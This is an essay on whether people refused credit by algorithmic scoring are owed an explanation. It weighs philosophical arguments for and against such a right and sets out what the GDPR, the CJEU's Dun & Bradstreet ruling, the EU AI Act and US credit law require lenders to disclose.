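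A rule that seems senseless may still be a good one. London, another critic Buijsman discusses, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He thinks that evidence of good results should decide which algorithms to use, as it does for treatments. Buijsman answers that a doctor can still give reasons for choosing a treatment, for instance that it has helped patients with similar symptoms. The cases also differ because the patient benefits from the aspirin she takes, while the penalty hurts the applicant and benefits the lender by making its predictions more accurate.

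The cut-off didn't come from the fitted formula, and it needs a justification too. If a repaid loan earns the lender g and a default costs it c, then lending to someone who repays with probability p is profitable on average when pg > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(g + c). So 0.50 is the break-even point only if a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. A lender that earned 20 on each good loan and lost 60 on each bad one would break even at 0.75. The applicant couldn't learn from any explanation of her score why the lender chose 0.50, or whether anyone there had considered something other than profit.

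### What giving reasons does in law

Courts and public bodies had to give reasons for their decisions long before lenders used models. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four functions of giving reasons: improving decisions, respecting people's autonomy, supporting due process and strengthening the institution's authority.

A judge who has to write down her reasons works more slowly and may discover gaps in the argument for the result she favoured. She also expects others to read her reasons, and giving them commits her to deciding similar cases in the same way. Juries usually give no reasons, but having to deliberate until they agree also disciplines their judgement. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that reason-giving is mainly a tool for restraining human judgement. Explanation methods don't restrain a model in this way, because producing an explanation doesn't change the model's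 prediction.

That is true of a single score, but people choose the inputs and the cut-off. A lender that had to tell rejected applicants they were penalised for applying at two in the morning might well drop the penalty. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations could influence developers, auditors and deployers in ways like this, but they want evidence that it happens.

Giving someone reasons also treats her as a person who can weigh them and answer back. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine-generated explanation can do this, since a machine doesn't acknowledge anyone. But the lender would be the one showing the applicant respect, so software could draft the letter as long as someone there takes responsibility for the reasons and will listen to a reply.

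Due process includes the right to a hearing and the right to contest a decision. Reasons help a person decide whether to appeal and what to argue. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think current explanation methods give that person only a clue, which experts would have to follow up. Their example is a plot of Shapley values that an ordinary person could hardly read, but it comes from a scientific paper on biological age, and a lender could send its customers something simpler. "We would have accepted you without the missed payment" takes no statistics to understand, and it may be enough to start an appeal for someone whose record is wrong. Their doubts are more convincing for an applicant who thinks the rule itself is unfair, because neither an attribution nor a counterfactual gives reasons for the rule.

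Finally, giving reasons makes an institution seem accountable and legitimate, which makes people more willing to accept its decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think current methods are very good at this, which worries them because an explanation can raise trust in a system whether or not the system deserves it. They cite a review by Nunes and Jannach of several hundred papers up to 2017, in which research on explanations for transparency levelled off or declined while research on trust, persuasion and user satisfaction grew. These figures are old and describe researchers' aims, so they are weak evidence of how lenders behave. Still, lenders have a clear incentive to give convincing reasons, because an applicant who is convinced is less likely to appeal, and this saves the lender money even when the refusal was a mistake.

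## Whether people are owed an explanation

A lender may explain its decisions because applicants who accept the explanation are less likely to appeal, but that doesn't show that it owes them one. Taylor (2023) points out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that good reasons for giving explanations don't by themselves establish a right to them. Explanations of automated decisions could help people judge whether a decision was fair, plan what to do next and notice when a system harms society. Establishing a right also requires showing that benefits like these justify the burden on whoever must explain.

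### The argument from self-advocacy

In 2009 the city of Washington, D.C. introduced a model that scored its teachers, and it used the scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to tell them why their colleagues had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to introduce a moral right to explanation. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and she thinks that such a limit needs a strong defence because it can be a burden on them and on others. Her defence has three premises:

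1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", and opaque institutions threaten it.
2. Explanations protect this interest better than the alternatives do.
3. The cost of explaining is one that nobody could reasonably reject.

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to tell decision-makers what one needs and values, to adjust one's behaviour to the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The refused applicant adjusts to the rules if she clears the missed payment and applies again, and she holds the lender to account if she shows that the missed payment never happened. These abilities depend on each other. It makes little sense for her to spend a year repairing her credit record unless she can be fairly confident that the lender corrects its errors.

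Vredenburgh thinks this interest is weighty in hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid. The people at the top write the rules and have discretion in applying them, and each department knows only part of the rules and the facts. She argues that such an institution's power over people is legitimate only if they can follow its rules and get its mistakes corrected. Most people accept something like this about punishment, which seems illegitimate if the accused had no chance to obey the law. She intends the argument to cover opaque bureaucracies that use no computers, such as the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, which never tells Josef K. what he has done.

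Nobody has to deal with a particular lender, but Vredenburgh argues that private institutions also count as non-voluntary when they distribute goods that matter for justice, because people would lose too much by staying out. Her example is fair access to credit, which people need in a society where they must own property to carry out their plans. This is convincing for a mortgage but much less so for a loan to buy a sofa. The argument is also stronger for lenders as a group than for any single lender. An applicant refused without explanation by one lender can try another if they use different rules, but if they all buy the same score from the same company, a single mistake could exclude her from all of them.

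### Whether explanations are necessary

Vredenburgh wants lenders to give people explanations based on rules. In a causal explanation, the lender would tell a rejected applicant, for example, that a low income and a missed payment brought her score down to 0.35, and that its rule is to refuse anyone below 0.50. In a normative explanation, it would justify that rule by giving the reasons for it. The lender would have to provide both, because if it could choose whether to explain, people would still depend on its goodwill.

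Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of one bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public decisions need reasons the public can accept, and a right to an account of an entire decision system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

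This objection has some force in the refused applicant's case. If she could see her whole file and have errors corrected, she could find the false missed payment without learning how much it counted. But the file wouldn't tell her whether clearing a real missed payment would be enough to get the loan. The lender could put a calculator on its website that showed people which changes would be enough, but that would be a way of giving counterfactual explanations. So Karlan and Kugelberg's objection seems stronger against a right to a full account of the model than against a right to a sentence or two about what would have changed the result. Their claim that the remaining cases are rare is also hard to check, since applicants who get no explanation will often not find out that their refusal was unjustified.

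Another alternative is to give people information about the whole system. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes proposals, one of them his own, under which organisations would publish what a system is for, how they turned that purpose into a technical specification, how well the system performs, and how well human oversight works. He thinks this would give people good grounds to protest against a system as a whole. It would not help them much to challenge a single decision, and a system that is acceptable in general can still get one person's case wrong.

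### Whether a model has reasons to give

Taylor's main objection concerns the kind of explanation that people would need. She assumes that we can at least partly explain an event by citing something without which it wouldn't have happened. But which factor we should cite depends on what the person wants to know. In her example, a lender turns down a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. That explanation is enough for someone who only wants to succeed next time. Someone who wants to know whether the lender is fair also has to know why loan history counts. It might count because it is a sign of responsible borrowing, or simply because it goes with being well off, which would be less fair and could entrench existing inequality.

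At that point the applicant is asking for a reason, meaning a motive and a justification, and Taylor doubts that an automated system has any. She compares the request to asking a cloud why it rained on you. She also doubts that anyone can reliably identify which factors made the difference in very complex systems. An explanation that exists only in principle doesn't help someone who has been refused.

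The worry about difference-makers is not very serious for credit decisions, because staff can re-score an applicant's file with one entry changed, even without seeing the formula. With dozens of inputs, they would have to choose which changes to try and might miss a useful one, but whatever they found would be true of the model.

As for the worry about reasons, nobody at the lender decided on the joint penalty, which the fitting procedure produced from past repayments. But people chose the inputs and the cut-off, presumably for reasons. Taylor accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy" in this way, but adds that companies usually keep those reasons hidden too. That describes the problem well, but it is a poor argument against a right to explanation, because a right would be a way to make companies reveal those reasons.

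Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny as something women face, whatever is in misogynists' minds. On this view, if a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, and nobody has to find out why it does so. Taylor admits that it's unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanation. They work quite well for checking fairness between groups, but they do little to help an applicant plan, since she can't learn what to change from the lender's refusal rate for people like her.

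### What a right would cost

Taylor also thinks a right to explanation would require far more scrutiny of companies than actuaries and bank managers ever faced, and would mean overhauling banking, medicine, policing and much else. She doesn't regard the difficulty as an objection in itself, but it means the case for the right has to be very strong.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) raise a different problem, that requiring detailed explanations can make decisions worse. They accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy, but say an explanation serves it only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and can't set them in advance. The conflict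 arises for human decision-makers and, they argue, in a similar form for AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to detailed explanations, and that where someone does owe one, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust.

Hiring could be an example. A manager choosing the first head of a new department may learn what the job requires only by talking to the candidates. If she has to defend her choice by criteria an outsider can check, she may fall back on degrees and years of experience and ignore what she learned.

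Ordinary consumer lending is much less open-ended. The lender decides in advance to predict repayment from particular records, and it can measure how much accuracy it loses by using a model that people can follow. In the comparisons of models for data in tables, that loss was modest for good additive models. Cordasco and Véliz's objection would be more serious for a bank judging an untested business idea. Their objection is also to detailed explanations, and a short one can be quite useful to the applicant. A lender can tell her that she would have passed without the missed payment, without making its model less accurate.

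### Kim and Routledge on trust

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from consent. Companies ask people to agree to the use of their data, and agreeing means little without some explanation of what the company will do. With machine learning, the company often can't give a complete explanation beforehand, because it doesn't know what patterns the model will find or what later uses it will think of. Their argument runs as follows:

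1. Informed consent to algorithmic decision-making is incomplete unless the company also gives an assurance that people can trust it.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is unique in helping to give that assurance.
3. So a right to explanations after the event helps to complete informed consent in a way that nothing else does.

The trust they have in mind requires the company to commit to answering for what happens, but not to care about its customers. Similarly, someone who makes a promise invites another person to rely on it and has to answer for breaking it.

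Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People whom a company has harmed or wronged have a right to a "remedial" explanation. One example is the Apple Card, a credit card launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019. A husband received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that compensation would not have been enough, because without an explanation nobody can tell what needs correcting and who should correct it, and because a genuine apology includes an account of what went wrong. Everyone else whose data the company uses has a right to an "updating" explanation. Trust ought to change with the evidence, so a person who agreed to something last year needs to know what the company has done since.

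They also describe what such explanations could contain for a model that adds up weighted inputs. A generic explanation names the inputs with the largest weights. A specific explanation names the inputs with the largest impact on one person, where impact is the weight multiplied by that person's value. In the loan formula, someone with a good income and a missed payment has an impact of 0 from income and −0.10 from the missed payment, so a generic explanation that began with low income would not help them. If the lender left the joint penalty out of the refused applicant's explanation, it would tell her that the missed payment lowered her score by 0.10, when clearing it would raise her score by 0.25.

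Kim and Routledge's argument is limited by its premise about consent. They acknowledge that a right to explanation loses much of its basis wherever consent is unnecessary or someone has a good reason to do without it. If a lender may look up an applicant's payment history without asking her, she would have less claim to an explanation than if it had asked. That seems odd, since being refused a loan affects her in the same way. Consent also means less when a person needs a mortgage and every lender sets similar terms. Vredenburgh's argument has an advantage here because it gets stronger as people have less choice.

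The claim that explanations are unique is also doubtful. Kim and Routledge compare a possible government check on algorithms to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, which assures patients that their consent is sound. Most patients who trust an approved medicine have never asked how it works, and an independent audit could perhaps assure loan applicants in the same way. An auditor who looked at overall results might still miss an applicant with a false entry in her record, so audits and explanations would protect against different mistakes.

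### Agency, power and reciprocity

Some philosophers base the right to an explanation on people's ability to run their own lives. According to Buijsman, Vaassen argues that people can't shape their lives by their own goals if the decisions that affect them are inexplicable, and Chan makes a related argument about patients and their dignity. In a more detailed version, a person needs relevant knowledge to weigh reasons and act on them. She has a right to an explanation if the matter is important to her plans and some person or institution is responsible for giving her that knowledge. Its defenders compare withholding an explanation to lying, since both can leave a person choosing without knowing what her options are.

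An explanation would help the refused applicant even if she couldn't change the reason for the refusal, because she may have to decide whether to save for another year, ask her parents for money or give up on buying a house. Taylor gives the example of a health insurer that turns someone down because of an existing illness. The person can't change that, but can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system. A lender that bought its model may not have the knowledge the applicant needs, but it chose to rely on a model it couldn't explain, so it is hard to see why she should bear the consequences.

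Seth Lazar, as both Taylor and Buijsman summarise him, argues that automated systems create and intensify relations of power. When someone exercises power on other people's authority, those people must be able to find out whether that person uses it legitimately, and they need explanations to do so. Good results don't remove this need, because people who merely benefit from power they can't examine are not governing themselves.

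On this argument, a lender owes an explanation mainly to the public. A refusal letter isn't enough, because the public needs to know what the lender predicts, who chose the cut-off and whom the lender tends to refuse. How much an organisation must explain then depends on how far it governs people. A government office that decides on welfare benefits clearly does. A company whose credit score nearly every lender uses comes close, since it affects who can buy a home and where. A small lender with many competitors has much less power, and it seems excessive to hold it to the standards of a government.

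In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) prefer to begin with duties. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they think a moral duty binds two people only if each could imagine being in the other's place and would accept the same reasons there. A business owner who asks a bank to judge her application on its merits has to accept that an applicant could ask the same of her if she worked at the bank. Brand and Nannini argue that AI can never be part of such a relationship, because it isn't vulnerable or mortal like people and can't change places with them. So the duty falls on the person who uses the system. An officer who approves a score without knowing the reasons for it is, in their view, acting as the system's instrument, and the only reason he could give the applicant is that the AI produced that score. An explanation lets him consider the reasons and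 adopt or reject them.

This makes the officer the person who most needs an explanation, because without one he can't treat the applicant as he should. But he might have a reason besides "the AI said so". If he knows that only 35% of past borrowers with this score repaid, he could tell her that, and he would have to accept it as a reason in her place. Changing places doesn't settle the matter either, because someone might sincerely prefer an opaque but accurate model to a moody officer, whether she was the applicant or the officer. Brand and Nannini would have to argue that such a person is wrong to accept a refusal without reasons, which their opponents deny. And if the lender refuses people with no officer involved, the reasons that matter are those of whoever decided to let the model do it.

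### If the model is reliable enough

Several philosophers think we can use an opaque system if it's reliable. London, who compared opaque algorithms to aspirin, warns that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones can hurt patients whose diseases go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma rely on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, whether or not the believer can say why. A doctor could then be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose recommended by a reliable system. They also require more than good test results. Software meant to recognise criminals by their faces would fail their standard even if it did well in a test, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

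Durán and Jongsma also object that an explanation tool would itself need explaining. If a heat map is supposed to show how a network works, people need a reason to believe the heat map. Buijsman replied in a 2023 paper that this regress doesn't affect every method. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, identifies a change that would alter the output. The lender can check this by re-scoring the applicant's file with that change, without needing another explanation.

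Krishnan, another critic of the demand for explanations, argues that other tools can serve the purposes explanations are supposed to serve. Discrimination, for example, shows up in the distribution of outcomes, including for loans. She also thinks that an officer who disagrees with a model needs to know only which inputs it used. Buijsman doubts this. The officer and the model may both have used income and the missed payment and still disagree, and then the officer needs to know how the model weighed them to decide whether to trust its judgment or his own.

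Buijsman's 2026 paper treats these views as appeals to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but we accept the procedure because it usually reaches the right result, and we accept each verdict because it came from that procedure. In the same way, a refusal would be justified because a good enough model produced it.

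Suppose that 1,000 applicants have a low income and a recent missed payment, and that the model's score of 0.35 is exactly right for the group, so 350 of them would repay. If the lender refuses them all, it makes the right decision in 650 cases, and no model with only these two inputs can do better. Now suppose that 100 of the applicants have just returned from parental leave and that 80 of those would repay. If the lender accepted these 100 and refused the rest, it would gain 80 good borrowers and 20 bad ones, and would be right in 710 cases. But the applicants would have no reason to mention their leave unless they knew that their income had counted against them. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want explanations. The lender could get the same improvement by adding a question about leave to its form, but someone there would have to think of it.

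It is also difficult to prove that a model's refusals are reliable. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) singles out AI outputs that someone can verify independently. A lender can verify its approvals by seeing whether the borrowers repay, but it can verify its refusals only by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse. So it has the least evidence about its refusals, which are the decisions it most needs to justify.

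Buijsman's own reply is that an accurate model would not be enough even if only outcomes mattered, because a loan officer may ignore good scores and follow bad ones, and because people need to know the reasoning behind a decision in order to correct it. An applicant who thinks the lender has her facts right but weighs them badly can't show this with only error rates and a copy of her data. Buijsman concedes that this argument fails wherever an opaque system leads to better decisions overall despite these problems.

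He also replies that a fair procedure matters even when it doesn't improve the result. He quotes Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that people should get a chance to be heard and to present evidence even if the right decision would be reached without it. Grant, Behrends and Basl similarly ask what a decision-maker owes people beyond an explanation. The applicant could receive a perfect account of her score and still have nobody to tell about the parental leave. But a hearing doesn't help her much if she doesn't know what she has to answer, so she needs both.

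Buijsman wants somebody to be able to explain the final decision, but he doesn't conclude that lenders must explain their models. He thinks that nobody can yet explain the most complex AI systems properly, so a strict requirement to explain them would keep these systems out of all high-stakes work, even where they'd help. He takes an example from Zerilli and colleagues, in which a health insurer uses AI to screen claims. The insurer automatically pays any claim that scores high enough. An employee evaluates the rest without help from the AI and approves a sizable portion of them. Anyone whose claim is refused can ask the employee who refused it for an explanation.

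A lender could copy this by approving everyone with a score of at least 0.50 and sending the others to an officer who wouldn't see the score. He would read the applicant's file, perhaps ask about her income, hear about the leave, and give his own reasons if he still refused. This seems the most practical way to give the applicant a proper explanation when the model is a real black box. But the officer will soon notice that he gets only the applicants the model doubted, so he may be stricter with them. Reviewing every refusal by hand also costs money, which borrowers may end up paying. And Buijsman's claim that nobody needs to contest an approval holds for an insurance payment but not for a loan, because a borrower is also worse off with a loan she can't afford.

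### Whether this is a double standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer may refuse someone because of her accent and sincerely believe he did it because of her income, and nobody can look inside his mind to check. Zerilli and his co-authors therefore argue that people who demand explanations from algorithms apply a double standard. London raises the same issue about doctors. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that people have no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than they do for similar areas of policy that rely on social or natural science.

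Vredenburgh has the simplest answer, since she holds human and automated decision-makers to the same standard. An applicant refused without explanation by an officer is as unable to plan or object as one refused by a computer. The agency argument therefore needs no special rule for machines. A refusal is also never purely automated, because people chose the training data and the cut-off and decided to use the model on applicants, so there is always a person to ask.

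Kim and Routledge agree that the same principles should apply to algorithms and to other practices, but they see one difference. A surgeon can describe an operation fairly completely beforehand, while a company can't say in advance what its algorithm will do with people's data. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because they also cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that doctors can never tell patients everything in advance, and use it to explain why consent needs trust. Unpredictability is a matter of degree in both settings. The contrast also doesn't apply to a lender that fits its formula once and then leaves it unchanged.

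Günther and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, argue that automated systems should meet an even higher standard of transparency than human beings, according to Taylor. At least two considerations support this view in lending. A bad formula treats every similar applicant in the country the same way, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants he handles. The lender can also test a formula in ways that it can't test an officer, so it can give more trustworthy answers about the formula at very little cost.

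But unlike the formula, the officer can listen to the applicant, change his mind and be embarrassed by a bad reason. Buijsman notes that others can judge even an imperfect human explanation when they decide whether to agree. These differences suggest expecting an exact account of what would have changed the result from a formula, and a willingness to discuss the result from an officer. A lender that lets the formula refuse people by itself has to provide that discussion in some other way, even if some of its officers never listened either.

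## What the law requires to be disclosed

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a general moral right to explanation, but legislators have created several narrower duties to explain. In the European Union, a refused loan applicant can turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and eventually to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. In the United States, she can turn to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974, long before lenders used today's machine learning. These laws specify the four elements of a disclosure duty differently.

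| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | What | What for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation that decides how to use the data | People whose data it uses for fully automated decisions | That it makes such decisions, their logic and their likely consequences | Fair and transparent use of data |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same organisation | Anyone among them who asks | The same, including how it reached the result in her case | Giving her view and contesting the decision |
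| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The deployer | Instructions, accuracy and known limits | Interpreting and using outputs properly |
| AI Act, Article 50 | The provider or the deployer | People who meet an AI system or its products | That AI is involved | Preventing deception |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A person whom a decision harms | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Exercising her rights |
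| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | A refused applicant | The principal reasons | Discouraging discrimination and showing her what to improve |

### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A lender may still refuse loans automatically if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. These safeguards don't include an explanation. Recital 71 does mention one, and it gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision, but recitals help courts interpret the regulation and don't create duties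 by themselves.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" around the time they obtain the data, when there is no decision to explain yet. Article 15 lets people ask for information later, but it uses the same words, so it seemed to entitle them only to the same general information. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information isn't meaningful unless it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

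The wording allows both readings. If Article 15 covers only the system in general, the lender could tell the refused applicant something it might have printed on the application form, such as that it scores people on income and payment history. She already knows her own income and payment history, and this answer wouldn't tell her whether either was the reason for the refusal.

### A phone contract at ten euros a month

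The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), largely settled the dispute in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer whom the judges call CK, relying on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more.

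The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford ten euros a month. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. The company disclosed nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

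CK challenged the council's decision in the administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert concluded that it had to disclose at least her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different people received the same value. The company would also have to disclose the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

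The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Its main argument was that the purpose of the information is to let people state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges also compared translations of the regulation. Some stress that the information must be useful or relevant, others that it must be important, and the English and German words can also mean that it must be intelligible. The judges concluded that the information must meet all of these requirements.

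The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula alone would not be enough, and neither would a description of every step, because most people could not use either. The company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated, which was the defence earlier commentators feared most. It still has to find a method that gives true explanations of a complicated model.

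The judges mentioned that a court could accept an explanation of how far different data about the person would have led to a different result, known as a counterfactual explanation. For the refused loan, "you would have passed with a higher income, or without the missed payment" would probably be enough. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would be riskier, because the CJEU also requires that people can understand which of their data the organisation used. A feature attribution could meet that requirement if the lender put it into words, but a chart of Shapley values would hardly count as plain language.

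The right seems to cover explanation but not justification. Under the official guidelines that the CJEU relied on, organisations should tell people about "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in reaching a decision. Because of that "or", a lender could apparently comply by naming income and missed payments, without saying why it chose a cut-off of 0.50.

### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

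The court in Vienna also asked whether CK must be able to verify what the company told her. The CJEU answered only in part. She can check her personal data, because anyone may ask an organisation for a copy of theirs, and the company has to explain why the actual assessment differed from the score it sent her. But the judges did not say that she must receive enough information to test the explanation herself.

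A data protection authority or a court may be able to test an organisation's explanation because of the CJEU's ruling on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state can't decide this in advance, because EU law requires an authority or court to weigh the interests in each case. An organisation that thinks the information is secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The judges recalled that weighing the interests should not end in a refusal to give the person any information.

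This is close to what Cofone and Strandburg recommend for details that are too sensitive to publish. It is much better for applicants than a blanket exemption, but the balancing happens only after somebody complains. An Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get the explanation.

### When a person signs the refusal

Articles 13 to 15 guarantee this information only for fully automated decisions. If the loan officer reads the applicant's file, considers her parental leave and refuses her anyway, the applicant can still get a copy of her data, but these provisions don't require the lender to explain the model's logic. A lender whose officers think about each case can therefore owe less of an explanation than one that lets the model refuse people by itself. However, the officer must have a real influence on the decision. Under the guidelines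 of the European data protection authorities, a lender can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely approve whatever the model returns.

The CJEU had already widened the rule in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. This is why Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation even though the phone operator refused her. An applicant may therefore have to ask a company she has never dealt with for an explanation. If the lender only buys a model and runs it on its own applicants, she would have to ask the lender.

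The European Commission wants to change Article 22 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Article 15 refers to the decisions described in Article 22, so the change could also affect which decisions people can ask about. An early draft in the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, seems to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed this. Negotiations continued, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) went to a meeting on 27 May. Until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a change, the wording that the CJEU interpreted remains the law.

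### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The AI Act puts most of its duties on what it calls high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in an annex to the act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force six days before that date. According to National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the act that marks every change, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

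Article 13, one of the postponed duties, concerns the user more than the decision subject. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may perform worse and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its outputs, overrule them and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the act calls automation bias.

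This could be more useful to the loan officer than a list of reasons. If the instructions said that the model often underestimates people returning from parental leave, he would know when to distrust a score of 0.35. But he might not get an explanation of each score. The provider has to describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", so it could apparently sell a black box with thorough documentation. Rudin's weaker rule would also make the provider report how accurate a transparent model would have been, which the law does not require.

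From December 2027, lenders will also have to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. They will have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and send the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Generative systems that were on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Deployers must disclose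 deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

None of this requires an explanation of any output. Someone who asks a chatbot about her rash must be told that it is a chatbot, but this article doesn't require the company behind it to tell her what the answer is based on or how often such answers are wrong. The article wouldn't help the refused applicant either, because she never interacts with the scoring model.

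### Article 86 and the date it starts

Article 86 is the closest the AI Act comes to a right to explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who thinks they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only so far as other EU law doesn't already give her this right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated refusals. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation when an officer made the decision with the help of a score.

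A suitable answer might say that the model scored her below the lender's cut-off, that an officer reviewed the file and found no reason to depart from the score, and that the decision was based on her low income and missed payment. The article does not require the lender to disclose the formula. A Shapley value or counterfactual could help the lender write the letter, but neither would be enough alone, because the lender must also tell her what the officer did.

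It is less clear when people can first use this right. The amending law postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in another chapter, which covers remedies among other things. Read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave before the amendment. However, it only covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. An applicant could still argue that the right already applies, because the legislators postponed the other duties but not this one, and the annex already names credit scoring.

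The lender's position seems stronger, mainly because of a transitional rule in Article 111. High-risk systems already in use when the high-risk chapter started to apply fall under the act only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. By this rule, a lender that installed its model in 2026 and never redesigned it would owe no explanation under Article 86, perhaps not even after December 2027. Courts may read the provisions differently, but an applicant refused by a private lender in 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

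### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American rule is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score.

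The official commentary on the regulation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. The lender must include every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see its connection with creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that penalised people for applying after midnight would therefore have to list the time of application in its letters, but it wouldn't have to explain the penalty.

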